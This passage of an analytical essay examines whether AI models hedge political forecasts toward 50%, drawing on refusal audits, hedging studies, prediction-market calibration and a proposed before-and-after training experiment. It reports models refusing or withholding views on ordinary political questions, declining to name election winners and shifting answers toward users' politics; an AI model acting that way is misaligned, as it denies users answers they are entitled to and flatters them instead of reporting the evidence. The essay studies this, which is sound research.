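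None of the eight requires a middle probability. The closest is avoidance. In Fisher and colleagues' example, a model is asked how much of a budget should go to schools and replies that schools serve children aged 5 to 18. They rate avoidance as safe and fair, but also as unclear and as taking control away from the user. An unsupported 50% has the same drawbacks and is harder to recognize as avoidance because it looks like a direct answer.

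Reasonable pluralism could also lead to a probability near 50% if a model assumed that two sides of a question must be equally likely. Fisher and colleagues warn that presenting opposing views equally can make a weak one look as credible as a strong one. A model that wrote one paragraph on each party's prospects might then give them similar odds because it had given them equal space.

Reflective neutrality is incompatible with calibration. Suppose the evidence supports 85%, and a model tells Democrats 95% and Republicans 75%. Its average answer is right, but the expected Brier score for each group's forecast is 0.01 worse than if the model had said 85%.

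*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a different standard, called maximum equal approval. On a controversial topic, as many people as possible on each side should agree that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the approval rate should be the same on both sides. This test suits the explanation around a forecast better than the forecast itself, because a bare number doesn't include anyone's perspective. If a developer applied it to the number anyway, and people approved of numbers close to their own beliefs, equal approval could favor the midpoint, as in the earlier example of two opposed camps of raters. Stray also rejects training an AI to have no effect on people's beliefs, because such an AI would lie to keep people from changing their minds. A 50% forecast chosen to avoid changing either side's expectations would do something similar.

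Fisher and colleagues tested how four models, all now old, answered different kinds of political questions. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o presented several reasonable views 99.3% of the time. The researchers also asked about 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they considered settled enough to answer directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gave several views on 68.8% of these and avoided another 16.7%. Rights are a matter of values, though, and human checkers agreed with the automatic labels only 75% of the time.

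### Refusals depend on the topic

Timoneda's September 2026 audit tested six systems in 7,500 conversations. Scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity in small talk, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges classified each reply as taking a position, stating one side as fact, or refusing.

"Refusal" here includes answers that describe both sides at length without endorsing either, so a high refusal rate doesn't mean that a model wouldn't discuss the subject. The judges also placed answers that took a position on a scale from 0 to 10. For climate change, 10 matches the scientific consensus that warming is serious and caused by humans.

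| System | Refusals on abortion | Refusals on climate change | Average climate position given to strong skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0% | 9.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 0% | 9.82 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0% | 6.78 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0% | 9.97 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0% | 9.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 16% | 9.47 |

Claude withheld its view on abortion in 92% of answers but never did so on climate change, even though both subjects divide Americans politically. That counts against the simplest form of spillover, in which any politically charged subject triggers a noncommittal answer. But climate change is an easy case because the science is settled. Forecasts always involve real uncertainty, which makes caution easier to justify.

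Gemma's 16% is a better sign that models can also be reticent on factual questions. Gemma took a position in at least 96% of its climate answers to most users, but in only 52% and 58% of its answers to the two groups of skeptics. The evidence was the same in every conversation, but the skeptics were more likely to object.

Grok changed its position with skeptics, averaging 9.64 with users who had revealed nothing about themselves and 6.78 with strong skeptics. This drop could reflect either flattery or a move toward the middle of the scale. Flattery should have kept Grok's answers near 10 with users who strongly accepted the science, but those answers averaged 8.35, so flattery can't explain all of the change. A test of political forecasts would also need users on both sides to distinguish the two explanations.

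The companies' written rules did not predict these results well. OpenAI's instruction not to have an agenda was in force when Timoneda collected the data, yet GPT-5.5 took a position in 93% of its answers on abortion. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), its average ranged from 4.82 to 8.40 depending on the user's politics. Anthropic also aims for neutrality, but Claude usually took no position. It took one in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and 3% of those to everyone else.

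Timoneda ran the Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek models locally, without the filters that companies can add to commercial products. The models' frequent refusals on abortion must therefore come largely from training, though the audit can't show which stage was responsible.

The audit also shows that refusals can easily be mistaken for moderation. If a refusal counts as a 5 on the abortion scale, Grok 3 averages 5.10 and its successor Grok 4.3 averages 4.72, so both look centrist. But in the answers that took a position, Grok 3 moved toward the user's side whether the user was liberal or conservative, while Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. Counting refused forecasts as 50% would mislead in the same way.

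### Which side gets the caveats?

In a study published in November 2026, Amayuelas and colleagues measured hedging in answers that did make an argument. Eleven models wrote passages for, against and about 14 political topics in 16 languages, and an AI judge rated the hedging in pairs of passages that argued opposite sides. On a 5-point scale, the average hedging rating was 0.43 points higher for passages against a position than for passages supporting it. Passages against a position had more hedging in all 11 models and all 16 languages. Across models, the difference ranged from 0.11 points in Gemini 3 Flash to 0.88 in Aya Expanse 32B.

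The "pro" side supported environmental policies on one topic but defense operations and national identity on others, so the gap does not measure left-wing or right-wing bias. Some of the gap may also come from the wording of the prompts. The models received requests to write some passages "supporting", "defending" or "promoting" a position, and others "opposing", "questioning" or "challenging" it. Questioning a policy is milder than opposing it, so it invites a more qualified answer.

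A separate rating measured whether the models were equally willing to help both sides. The judge found unequal help in 14.5% of pairs, mostly on gender, immigration and climate change. In those pairs, the models favored the pro side 11.5 times as often as the con side. The exact rate depends on the judge. On a smaller set of pairs, three AI judges found equal treatment in 85.9% to 97.2% of pairs, and no human raters checked these grades.

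A model can score well on helping both sides equally and still add more caveats for one side. Mistral Large treated the two sides alike in 98.8% of pairs, but its hedging gap was 0.29, larger than that of Kimi K2, which treated them alike in only 84.8%.

If one-sided hedging carried over to forecasts, it would bias them toward one side. Suppose a model halves the log-odds whenever it forecasts that a climate bill will fail, but doesn't adjust its forecasts that a bill will pass. It would still give 85% to a bill with an 85% chance of passing, but it would give about 30% to a bill with a 15% chance. The second forecast has only moved toward 50%, but the model is now too optimistic about climate bills overall.

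For these two bills, the calibration line from the first section would have a slope of 1.33 and an intercept of −0.58. The slope shows compression, and the negative intercept shows that bills pass less often than the model predicts. Forecasters who measured only the slope would see the caution but miss the political lean. Amayuelas and colleagues measured words in argumentative writing and didn't ask for probabilities, so this pattern may or may not appear in forecasts, which forecasters could check.

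### Models that wouldn't name a winner

A study of the 2024 US presidential election offers evidence closer to forecasting. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. The models usually refused to predict the winner, but their answers to other questions implied a forecast.

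A model can refuse to forecast an election result but still imply one through its estimates for groups of voters. If a model estimates that Kamala Harris will win 54% of women and 43% of men, and that women will cast 53% of the votes, those estimates imply that she will win about 48.8% of the total (0.53 × 54% + 0.47 × 43%).

Timoneda found a similar result on abortion. DeepSeek refused most direct questions, but it had already replied to each statement users made about their views. By the last statement, its replies averaged 2.92 on the abortion scale for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals. A model's refusal to answer one question therefore doesn't show that its other answers will be neutral or uninformative.

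The MIT study is evidence that these models had learned to withhold election forecasts. It doesn't show that they would have said 50% if they had agreed to predict the winner, and it leaves open whether models that do give forecasts skew the numbers. An expected vote share of 48.8% could correspond to a very low chance of winning or a fairly even one, depending on the likely error in the estimate and on how the votes fall across the states. Different breakdowns of the electorate might also imply different totals.

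Switzerland regularly holds national referendums on specific proposals, so researchers can test models on real questions instead of general slogans. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), Barmettler had models vote in 48 of these referendums. Most models leaned left on political questionnaires but voted like moderates in the referendums, and some were averse to change.

A model can have a centrist voting record without hedging, for example by voting firmly with the left on 24 proposals and firmly with the right on the other 24. An aversion to change also differs from hedging, because it produces a definite "no". If it carried over to forecasts, it would probably lower the stated chance that a proposal will pass, as in the forecasts that leaned toward the status quo in the FutureSearch audit. It would move a forecast toward 50% only when passage was likely.

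Barmettler's models looked progressive or centrist depending on the type of question, which is a good reason not to infer how a model forecasts from how it discusses values. Many models balance or withhold their views on value questions. The only way to learn whether this habit also makes their forecasts noncommittal is to test the probabilities they state.

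## Are politically charged forecasts hedged more than others?

People often hedge political forecasts more than others. On prediction markets, political prices tend to be closer to 50% than they should be, while sports prices in the last days before a result are about right. Nobody appears to have published a comparable calibration slope for language models on political questions alone. Several studies report models' accuracy by topic, and others find that models' estimates favor one party, but neither kind of result measures how much closer to 50% the models' probabilities are than they should be.

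### Political prices on prediction markets

A contract on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people commonly read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance. Le tested that reading on 353 million trades from the two exchanges. The table gives calibration slopes for politics and sports, grouped by how much time was left until the contract closed.

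| Time left | Kalshi, politics | Kalshi, sports | Polymarket, politics | Polymarket, sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 days | 1.52 | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| 2 days to 1 week | 1.83 | 1.04 | 2.08 | 1.03 |
| 1 week to 1 month | 1.83 | 1.24 | 1.67 | 0.95 |
| More than 1 month | 1.73 | 1.74 | 1.08 | 1.34 |

With a slope of 1.83, a political contract trading at 70 cents has about an 83% chance of paying out. A sports contract at the same price on Kalshi has about a 71% chance in the last week and about 74% in the weeks before that. If a party's true chance were 85%, its contract would trade at about 72 cents.

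Le also estimated the chances without assuming that the calibration line is straight. By that method, Kalshi contracts priced at 75 cents had an 89% chance of paying out in politics and a 78% chance in sports. The average gap between price and outcome was 11.7 percentage points in politics and no more than 2.2 points in any of the other five topics, which included finance and cryptocurrency.

The difference between politics and sports depends heavily on how long is left before a market closes. More than a month before closing, the two slopes are almost identical on Kalshi, and on Polymarket sports prices are more compressed than political ones. Comparisons between topics therefore need to use questions with the same time left.

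The estimate of 1.83 is also less precise than one would expect from the number of trades. Kalshi's 4.9 million political trades concern only about 850 events, and all the trades on one event depend on the same outcome. When Le allowed for this, the standard errors grew about fiftyfold. The estimate also gives large trades more weight. Counting every trade equally would lower the slope for the period from two days to a week by 0.54, to about 1.3, and a price of 70 cents would then mean a 75% chance. Among contracts that traded at every stage from more than a month out to the last day, the political slopes ranged from 1.24 to 1.63. Political prices are compressed on all these measures, but the amount varies a good deal.

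Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined the cheapest and most expensive contracts in 588 million Polymarket trades. In politics, buyers who paid less than 10 cents lost an average of 46 cents per dollar spent, while those who paid 90 cents or more earned 1.4 cents. Cheap contracts therefore paid out less often than their prices implied, and expensive ones more often, as expected if prices are compressed toward 50 cents. In sports, neither group's average return was distinguishable from zero.

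Cryptocurrency contracts had the same two-sided pattern as political ones, and so did contracts on culture and technology when each contract counted equally. At the extremes of the price range, sports looks more like the exception than politics does. The result for all topics together also depends on the weighting. Cheap contracts lost 6.3% on average when each contract had equal weight, but gained 4.1% when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe grouped related contracts into events and gave each event equal weight.

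*The knowability of the future*, a larger study of about one million contracts on four platforms, is more favorable to markets and describes their prices as highly calibrated across topics, despite systematic biases. A pooled result can hide a problem with political contracts, which made up only 3% of the Kalshi contracts in Le's data. Even so, a slope of 1.83 is hard to reconcile with good calibration in every topic, and the two studies may apply different standards.

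Le suggests that political markets attract traders with strong, opposing convictions, whose bets keep the price between the two sides' estimates. This resembles the earlier example of two camps of raters, except that these camps are trading rather than training a model. Le's data can't confirm this explanation, but they do show that political forecasts can be compressed without preference training.

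### How a model can inherit compression

A model that copies market prices will also copy their compression. Models can easily do this, because news articles quote betting odds and some benchmarks supply the market price with the question. *The copier line*, an analysis of 423,396 resolved market forecasts from ForecastBench, mentions one model whose forecasts matched the prices it saw almost perfectly (0.994, apparently a correlation). Of the 527 entries in the analysis, 442 scored significantly worse than they would have by copying the market price exactly, and none scored significantly better after correction for the number of tests.

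If a model copies the price of every Kalshi contract a few days before the contract closes, its slope will be 1.83 on politics and 1.04 on sports. A researcher who looked only at the model's forecasts would conclude that it hedges, and much more on politics, as the hypothesis predicts. Comparing it with its base model might not reveal the mistake. If only the post-trained model can use a search tool, the base model won't find the prices, and political forecasts will look more compressed after training.

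Comparing the model's log-odds with the market's would show how much of the compression comes from each. If the model copies the price, the log-odds will be equal. If its log-odds on political questions are only 80% of the market's, it will give a 70-cent contract a 66% chance, and its slope against the outcomes will be about 2.3. That slope is the market's factor of 1.83 multiplied by 1.25 (1 divided by 0.8) for the compression the model adds.

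Withholding prices from the prompt only partly solves the problem, because a model can also learn from human forecasts during training. Halawi and colleagues used the crowd's forecasts to choose their model's training examples. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on both outcomes and human forecasts, including Polymarket prices, to correct other models' forecasts. In principle, training on outcomes should reduce any compression, while training on prices should preserve it.

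### Models' results by topic

Four studies compare how well models forecast politics and other topics, all using small samples. Nel's KalshiBench had 55 questions on politics and 24 on elections. The Polymarket test by Li and colleagues had 64 later questions on politics, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave usable answers to 48 of them. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) used 25 questions on each of six topics. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on Metaculus questions, including more than 80 on politics and more than 80 on economics.

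| Study | Model | Political questions | Brier score | Comparison questions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nel | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 (elections) | 0.172 | 83 (sports) | 0.193 |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 | 64 | 0.179 | 243 (sports) | 0.205 |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 0.219 | 243 (sports) | 0.208 |
| Karkar and Chopra | GPT-5 | 25 | 0.21 | 25 (sports) | 0.28 |
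| Lu | o3 | More than 80 | 0.120 | More than 80 (economics) | 0.135 |

In most rows the model scored better on politics, but it may not have hedged less there, because scores also depend on how predictable the events are. Suppose the evidence supports 90% on every question about one topic and a model says 70%. Its expected Brier score is 0.13. On another topic the evidence supports 65% and the model says 65%, so its expected score is about 0.23. The model hedges only on the first topic but scores better there, since lower Brier scores are better.

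Claude scored well on Nel's election questions because they were easy. Only 21% of them ended in "yes", so a forecaster who said 21% every time would have scored 0.165, slightly better than Claude's 0.172. Always answering "no" would have been right 79% of the time, compared with 75% for Claude. On sports, 35% of the questions ended in "yes", and Claude beat a constant forecast of 35% by 0.034. Claude therefore added more information on sports than on elections, even though its election score was better. Nel doesn't report a score for the 55 questions on politics.

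The scores from Li and colleagues are too imprecise to show a pattern. Claude Opus 4.1's score on all 1,502 later questions had a margin of error of about 0.01, which implies a margin of roughly 0.05 for 64 questions. That margin is larger than the difference between the politics and sports scores for either Opus model, and the two models' differences have opposite signs.

Karkar and Chopra's Brier scores have the same problem with scales as Nel's. One example pairs "no" with 0.34, which looks like the probability of "yes", and another pairs "no" with 0.85, which must be confidence in "no".

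GPT-4.1's results confirm the mix-up. It answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its numbers had been chances of "yes" that agreed with its answers, its score could have been no worse than 0.34, even with complete certainty in every wrong answer and barely more than 50% for every right one. The accuracy figures don't depend on the scale, but each is based on only 25 questions. On politics, GPT-5 got 16 right without news articles and 18 with them.

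Lu's study is the most informative about hedging because some of the scores are too good for a noncommittal forecaster. A model that always forecasts between 35% and 65% can't get a Brier score better than 0.1225, even if it picks the right side every time. On politics, o3 scored 0.120, so some of its forecasts must have been outside that range, and many probably were, since it can't have been right about everything. So o3 doesn't reliably answer political questions with a number near 50%, though it may still hedge more mildly, such as by saying 75% when the evidence supports 85%.

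Eleven of Lu's 12 models did better on politics than on economics. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, which did worse than a coin flip on both. Lu suggests that the economic questions were harder because many of them asked whether a figure such as inflation would fall within a particular range. That difference in difficulty would affect a model's score whether or not the model hedged.

A survey study provides weak evidence that charged topics can make a model's predictions more uniform. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026), a language model predicted how individual Americans would answer 133 survey questions. On 40 of these, the predictions were no help in identifying which respondents would answer differently. These 40 included seven of nine items on Gaza, five of eight on Ukraine, and the respondent's choice in the 2024 presidential election.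 On the Gaza items and the presidential vote, the model gave nearly the same prediction for everyone, regardless of demographics.

These predictions lacked resolution on political subjects, which could reflect hedging but doesn't establish it. A model that gave every respondent a middling probability of voting for Harris would lack resolution, but so would one that confidently expected all of them to vote for her.

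### Errors that favor one side

If a model only pulls its forecasts toward 50%, it should lower an 85% chance for the Democrats and an 85% chance for the Republicans by the same amount. Some studies have found errors that differ by party.

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* examined models' predictions of how voters would rate Kamala Harris and Donald Trump in the 2024 exit polls. All nine models that gave usable figures for Harris predicted a higher favorable share than five conventional polls found. The median prediction was about 60%, which was 10 to 15 points above the polls' average, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted well above 80%. Because the polls showed opinion of Harris almost evenly divided, a pull toward 50% would have barely changed an accurate prediction, but these models' predictions moved away from 50%.

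The errors for Trump were smaller, typically 5 to 10 points, and their direction depended on which poll was the benchmark. Giving models internet access didn't correct the errors for either candidate. GPT-4o's prediction for Trump didn't change at all during the months of the study, so it was no help in telling a good month for him from a bad one.

We can't conclude that the models favored Harris. They were estimating other people's opinions, and their training data may have overrepresented her supporters. Harris had also been the candidate for only a few months, while Trump had been covered intensely for a decade. The benchmark is also imperfect, because the models predicted the answers of people who voted, while most of the polls surveyed all adults or all registered voters. That mismatch is unlikely to explain predictions above 80%.

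In *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*, Ghenis got forecasts by having models write scenes set in January 2026 in which an official reports the previous year's figures, with either Harris or Trump as president. Each model wrote 500 scenes for each measure. GPT-4o and xAI's Grok both projected better results under Harris, although they could have avoided taking sides by giving similar figures for both presidents.

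| Measure | Advantage under Harris, GPT-4o | Advantage under Harris, Grok |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person (2017 dollars) | $388 higher | $802 higher |
| Supplemental poverty rate | 1.76 points lower | 3.42 points lower |
| Fine particle pollution (micrograms per cubic meter) | 1.26 lower | 1.51 lower |

GPT-4o-mini's projections also favored Harris, while Claude and Gemini declined to make politically oriented predictions. No model in the experiment hedged by giving the candidates equal figures.

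Nobody can fully check these projections because Harris lost. A difference between the candidates isn't necessarily bias either, since an honest economist might expect their different policies to produce different results. The method's use of stories is also a weakness. Ghenis used them because earlier work had found that they improved forecasts, but most of Lu's models did worse when they wrote a script about two famous forecasters than when they answered directly. o3's Brier score, for example, worsened from 0.135 to 0.199.

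Models don't all err in the same direction. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) used two models to simulate voters in South Korea's 2025 presidential election. Qwen3 gave the progressive candidate, Lee, 61.3% of the vote, 11.8 points too high. EXAONE, a model trained mainly for Korean, gave the conservative candidate, Kim, 58.4%, 17.2 points too high. Both errors were partly due to the simulated voters casting no votes for a third candidate, but that can't explain why the models picked different winners.

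All these figures are vote shares, approval ratings or economic quantities, not probabilities of an event, so they don't show that models' probabilities lean the same way. Such a lean could make compression harder to detect. Suppose a model's only fault is adding 1 to the log-odds of every Democratic victory. It will turn a true 85% for a Democrat into 94%, which is too bold, and a true 85% for a Republican into 68%, which looks hedged.

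The result then depends on how the questions are worded. If "yes" always means a Democratic win, the calibration line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1, correctly indicating a lean without compression. If "yes" means a Democratic win on half of the questions and a Republican win on the rest, the lean acts like random error, and the slope falls below 1. A model that both leaned and hedged could then have a slope near 1 and appear well calibrated. Rewriting every question so that "yes" favors the same party avoids this problem.

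### An experiment that would isolate the effect

To find out whether preference training makes models hedge more on politics, researchers would have to test the same model before and after that training, on both charged questions and comparable uncharged ones. The best candidates are open models whose developers have published a version from every training stage, such as the OLMo-2 family. Researchers could see where any change happened by testing the base model, the model after it has learned from demonstrations, the model after preference training, and the finished model.

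All versions of the model would need the same plain-text prompt, because a chat format alone can change confidence. A base model only continues text, so the prompt would include a few solved examples, with probabilities spread evenly from low to high to avoid suggesting a typical answer. It would also include a fixed set of news articles from before the forecast date, with all betting odds and published forecasts removed. The researchers would ask each question many times and record every answer, to separate a shift in the model's typical estimate from a loss of variety in its answers.

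Choosing the uncharged questions is harder. People from both parties could first rate how much each likely outcome would please or upset them, without seeing any model's forecast. Researchers would then pair each charged question with an uncharged one that has the same time left to run and comes from a group with the same base rate. Matching on market price would be a mistake because equal prices can correspond to different chances. When a political contract and a sports contract both cost 70 cents a few days before closing, the political outcome has about an 83% chance and the sports outcome about 71%, so the evidence on the political question is stronger.

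The main result would be the change in slope on charged questions minus the change on uncharged ones (a difference in differences), as in this invented example.

| Questions | Slope before preference training | Slope after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged | 1.2 | 1.6 | +0.4 |
| Uncharged | 1.1 | 1.2 | +0.1 |

Here the difference in differences is 0.3. The subtraction removes compression the base model already had, including any it learned from market prices in its training text. It also removes any increase in caution that affects every topic equally. The remaining 0.3 is the extra compression on charged questions that appeared during preference training.

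The hypothesis requires both a positive difference in differences and a slope above 1 on charged questions after training. If the slopes fell to 0.9 on charged questions and 0.6 on uncharged ones, the difference in differences would be +0.2, but the model's political forecasts would still be slightly too extreme rather than noncommittal.

Random error in a model's forecasts lowers its slope, so if training made the model better at reading political news in particular, its political slope would rise without any hedging. A second test that changes only the party names and keeps the evidence the same would help rule this out.

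Two existing studies use parts of that method. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) measures how a model's vote on a motion changes when the prompt attributes it to a particular party. *Polistemics* (2026) replaces real party names with labels such as "Party A" to test whether differences come from the names or the evidence. For forecasts, researchers could write short descriptions of invented races, including polls, fundraising and past results. Each race would have three versions, one with the Democrats ahead, one with the Republicans ahead by the same margin, and one with anonymous labels.

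Asking the same questions with and without party names gives separate estimates of hedging and partisan lean. Suppose a model gives the leading party an 80% chance when the labels are anonymous, 75% when the leaders are Democrats and 65% when they are Republicans. The log-odds are 1.39, 1.10 and 0.62. The two named versions average 0.86, which is 38% lower than the anonymous version, so naming the parties has moved the forecast toward 50%. Half the difference between the named versions is 0.24, which measures the lean toward Democrats.

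Real names carry information, so some change from the anonymous version may be reasonable. If the base model changes its forecasts less than the preference-trained model, preference training becomes the more likely cause. The researchers would also have to vary the order of the names. In *FlockVote* (2025), a simulated voter switched from Harris to Trump when only the order of the candidates in the required answer format changed.

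### How many questions would it take?

Invented races have no outcomes, so a few hundred of them could give a fairly precise answer about party names. Calibration slopes need real outcomes, and those are noisy. If about two-thirds of a model's forecasts fall between 27% and 73%, and the true slope is between 1 and 1.5, a standard calculation for logistic regression gives roughly

standard error of the slope ≈ 3 / √n

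where n is the number of independent questions. With the 64 political questions from Li and colleagues, the standard error would be almost 0.4 and the margin of error about 0.7 either way. A slope of 1.5, which would be substantial compression, would be indistinguishable from a slope of 1. If the forecasts were bunched twice as tightly around 50%, the researchers would need two to three times as many questions for the same precision, so a heavily hedging model is especially hard to measure.

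The difference in differences combines four slopes, which adds to the error. Testing both versions of the model on the same questions offsets some of this, because a surprising outcome affects both slopes in a similar way. If the errors in the two slopes have a correlation of ρ, the number of questions needed on each side, charged and uncharged, is about

n ≈ 282 × (1 − ρ) / D²

where D is the difference in differences. This gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level.

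| Difference to detect | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,130 | 560 | 280 |
| 0.3 | 3,140 | 1,570 | 780 |
| 0.2 | 7,060 | 3,530 | 1,760 |

A reasonable plan would be to use about 1,600 charged questions and 1,600 uncharged ones, enough to detect a difference of 0.3 if the correlation is 0.5. The questions would have to be mostly about separate events. If there were five questions about each event, and their outcomes had a correlation of 0.2, the researchers would need 1.8 times as many questions, or about 2,800 of each kind.

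Testing more models wouldn't make up for a shortage of questions. Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved questions. With errors this correlated, averaging three models reduces noise only about as much as 1.2 independent models would.

Enough questions may already exist. Dai and colleagues collected 11,355 resolved questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, including 6,163 on politics and 1,960 on economics. But many of the political questions won't be charged. A model can also be tested fairly only on events after its training data ends, and only 1,614 questions across all topics resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. An older open model would have more usable questions, but it would probably forecast less well, and random errors in its forecasts would make its slopes harder to interpret.

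## Does a clear number look partisan, and when is it right to withhold one?

If an experiment like that found extra hedging on political questions, a developer could still defend the hedging. Telling millions of people that one party has an 85% chance of winning may look partisan and may even change the election's result. Whether this defense works depends on how people react to clear numbers and whether a middling number would do less harm.

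### Which answers people see as slanted

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had Americans compare AI models' answers to political questions. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) reports that 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations of 24 models on 30 topics. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Democrats also saw a left-leaning slant, but judged it milder than Republicans did.

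The researchers then instructed models to take a neutral stance. The new answers more often included words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". People found them less slanted, better and more trustworthy, and said they would be more likely to consider using a model that answered this way. The instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans.

Raters with these tastes would pull preference data toward neutral answers more strongly than the earlier two-camp example suggested. In the approval study by Stray and colleagues, each side on average still gave its highest rating to the answer that agreed with it, so the two sides' choices would partly cancel out. But in Hall's *AI's Political Architecture*, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to unslanted answers. If both sides chose the neutral answer in 65% of comparisons, its reward advantage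 would be 0.62, and training at β = 0.5 would multiply its odds by about 3.4.

Some of that preference may be circular, because people may call an answer unslanted when they simply like it. The neutrality instruction is better evidence because it changed the answers before anyone rated them.

The questions asked about values, not forecasts, such as whether to abolish the death penalty. The answers contained verbal hedges but no probabilities. Hall told Harrison that he planned to test issues with clear facts, and that people might see even a facts-only tone as biased.

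### How people react to polls and forecasts

Research on polls comes closer to the question. In *Is Bad News Biased?* (2020), partisans tended to see news stories about polls as biased against their candidate, especially when that candidate was behind. *When Polls Disagree*, a survey experiment before the 2016 presidential election, found that people considered polls more credible when their own candidate led. If a model gives one party an 85% chance of winning, some of the other party's supporters will probably call it biased.

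Partisans may not like a 50% forecast much better than one that favors the other side. Before the 2020 election, 87% of Democrats expected Joe Biden to win and 84% of Republicans expected Donald Trump to win, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Republicans and Democrats Expect Their Candidate to Win* (2020). The survey's lead author, Olivier Coibion, said that the two groups were not simply predicting narrow wins for their own side. A 50% forecast would have contradicted both groups about equally, which would have been its only political advantage.

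For *Swaying the Public?*, Yang, Cai and colleagues built a website that forecast governors' races during the 2022 midterms and tested how 1,327 people in 15 states reacted. Seeing a forecast from this unfamiliar source raised people's average trust in election forecasts by 0.50 points on a 7-point scale when the favorite was a Democrat and by 0.82 when the favorite was a Republican. Partisans reacted differently, and Republicans' trust depended on which party was ahead. Nevada was the only state of the 15 where the favorite lost, and trust there ended up an estimated 0.28 points lower than if the forecast had been right.

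In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people who received a strong warning about a chatbot's political bias found it less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations. Their general trust in AI chatbots fell by only 0.10. Developers have reason to care whether a chatbot looks biased, but these effects are modest.

### Do people dislike uncertain advice?

A developer might also fear that any honest probability will disappoint people because they want certainty. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event, then rated the advice or chose between advisors. Participants preferred confident advisors to ones who said they were "not sure", but they did not dislike advisors who gave a numerical probability or a range, or who said that one event was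 more likely than another. However, people disliked hearing "probably" from an advisor who otherwise seemed confident, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*.

In most of their later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that people were more likely to choose an advisor's forecast over their own when it came with a confidence interval. A confident explanation of an 85% forecast fits these preferences well, while a 50% forecast might do worse if people read it as "not sure". So if raters favor the midpoint on political questions, partisanship is a more likely reason than a general dislike of uncertainty.

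### Human forecasters have reasons to hedge too

Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* that incentives may shape how much uncertainty forecasters report, partly because their calibration is so hard to check. Yang and colleagues mention that wanting to avoid being "wrong" or to make voters more aware of an election could distort the uncertainty forecasters report.

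Forecasters also have incentives to give extreme probabilities. After the 2016 election, Gelman and Julia Azari asked sarcastically why a forecaster shouldn't say 98% and get more attention, since people will misunderstand 70% anyway. Published forecasts that year gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning, so fear of embarrassment had not driven forecasters toward 50%. Many of the highest numbers came from underestimating polling errors.

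Grimmer, Knox and Westwood argue that presidential elections are too rare for anyone to show that a forecaster is good at predicting them. If one forecaster hedges by saying 60% in every presidential election, another says 85%, and the true probability is always 85%, the second forecaster's Brier score would be better by 0.0625 on average. But single results vary so much that this gap would take about 33 elections, or roughly 130 years, to reach two standard errors. Developers can check a model much faster because it can forecast thousands of other events, though a good record on those doesn't guarantee good election forecasts.

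### Could a forecast change the election?

The most serious argument for withholding a number is that a forecast could keep people from voting. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 Americans a projection for an imaginary Senate race. People shown a projected vote share of 55% for a candidate expected that candidate to get 56.5% of the vote on average, but when shown the equivalent 87% chance of winning, they expected 64.6%.

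In a second experiment, 1,171 people played a game in which they could pay $1 to vote for their team, then won or lost $2 depending on the result. Stated chances 20 points away from 50% lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points, and chances 40 points away lowered it by 6.9. Changes in the projected vote share had no detectable effect.

Evidence from real elections is mixed. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) showed voters either the closest or the most lopsided recent poll for their state's governor's race. In 2010 the polls changed people's beliefs about how close the race was, but those beliefs had no effect on whether they voted. In 2014 the researchers mailed poll results to about 80,000 households and could rule out a turnout difference of more than 0.8 percentage points between those sent the close poll and those sent the lopsided one.

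These experiments used polls, not probabilities, and some people may have thrown the postcards away unread. *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout* (Biggers, Hendry and Huber, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion. Westwood and colleagues also cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls, which leave much less doubt about the result than a forecast made in August.

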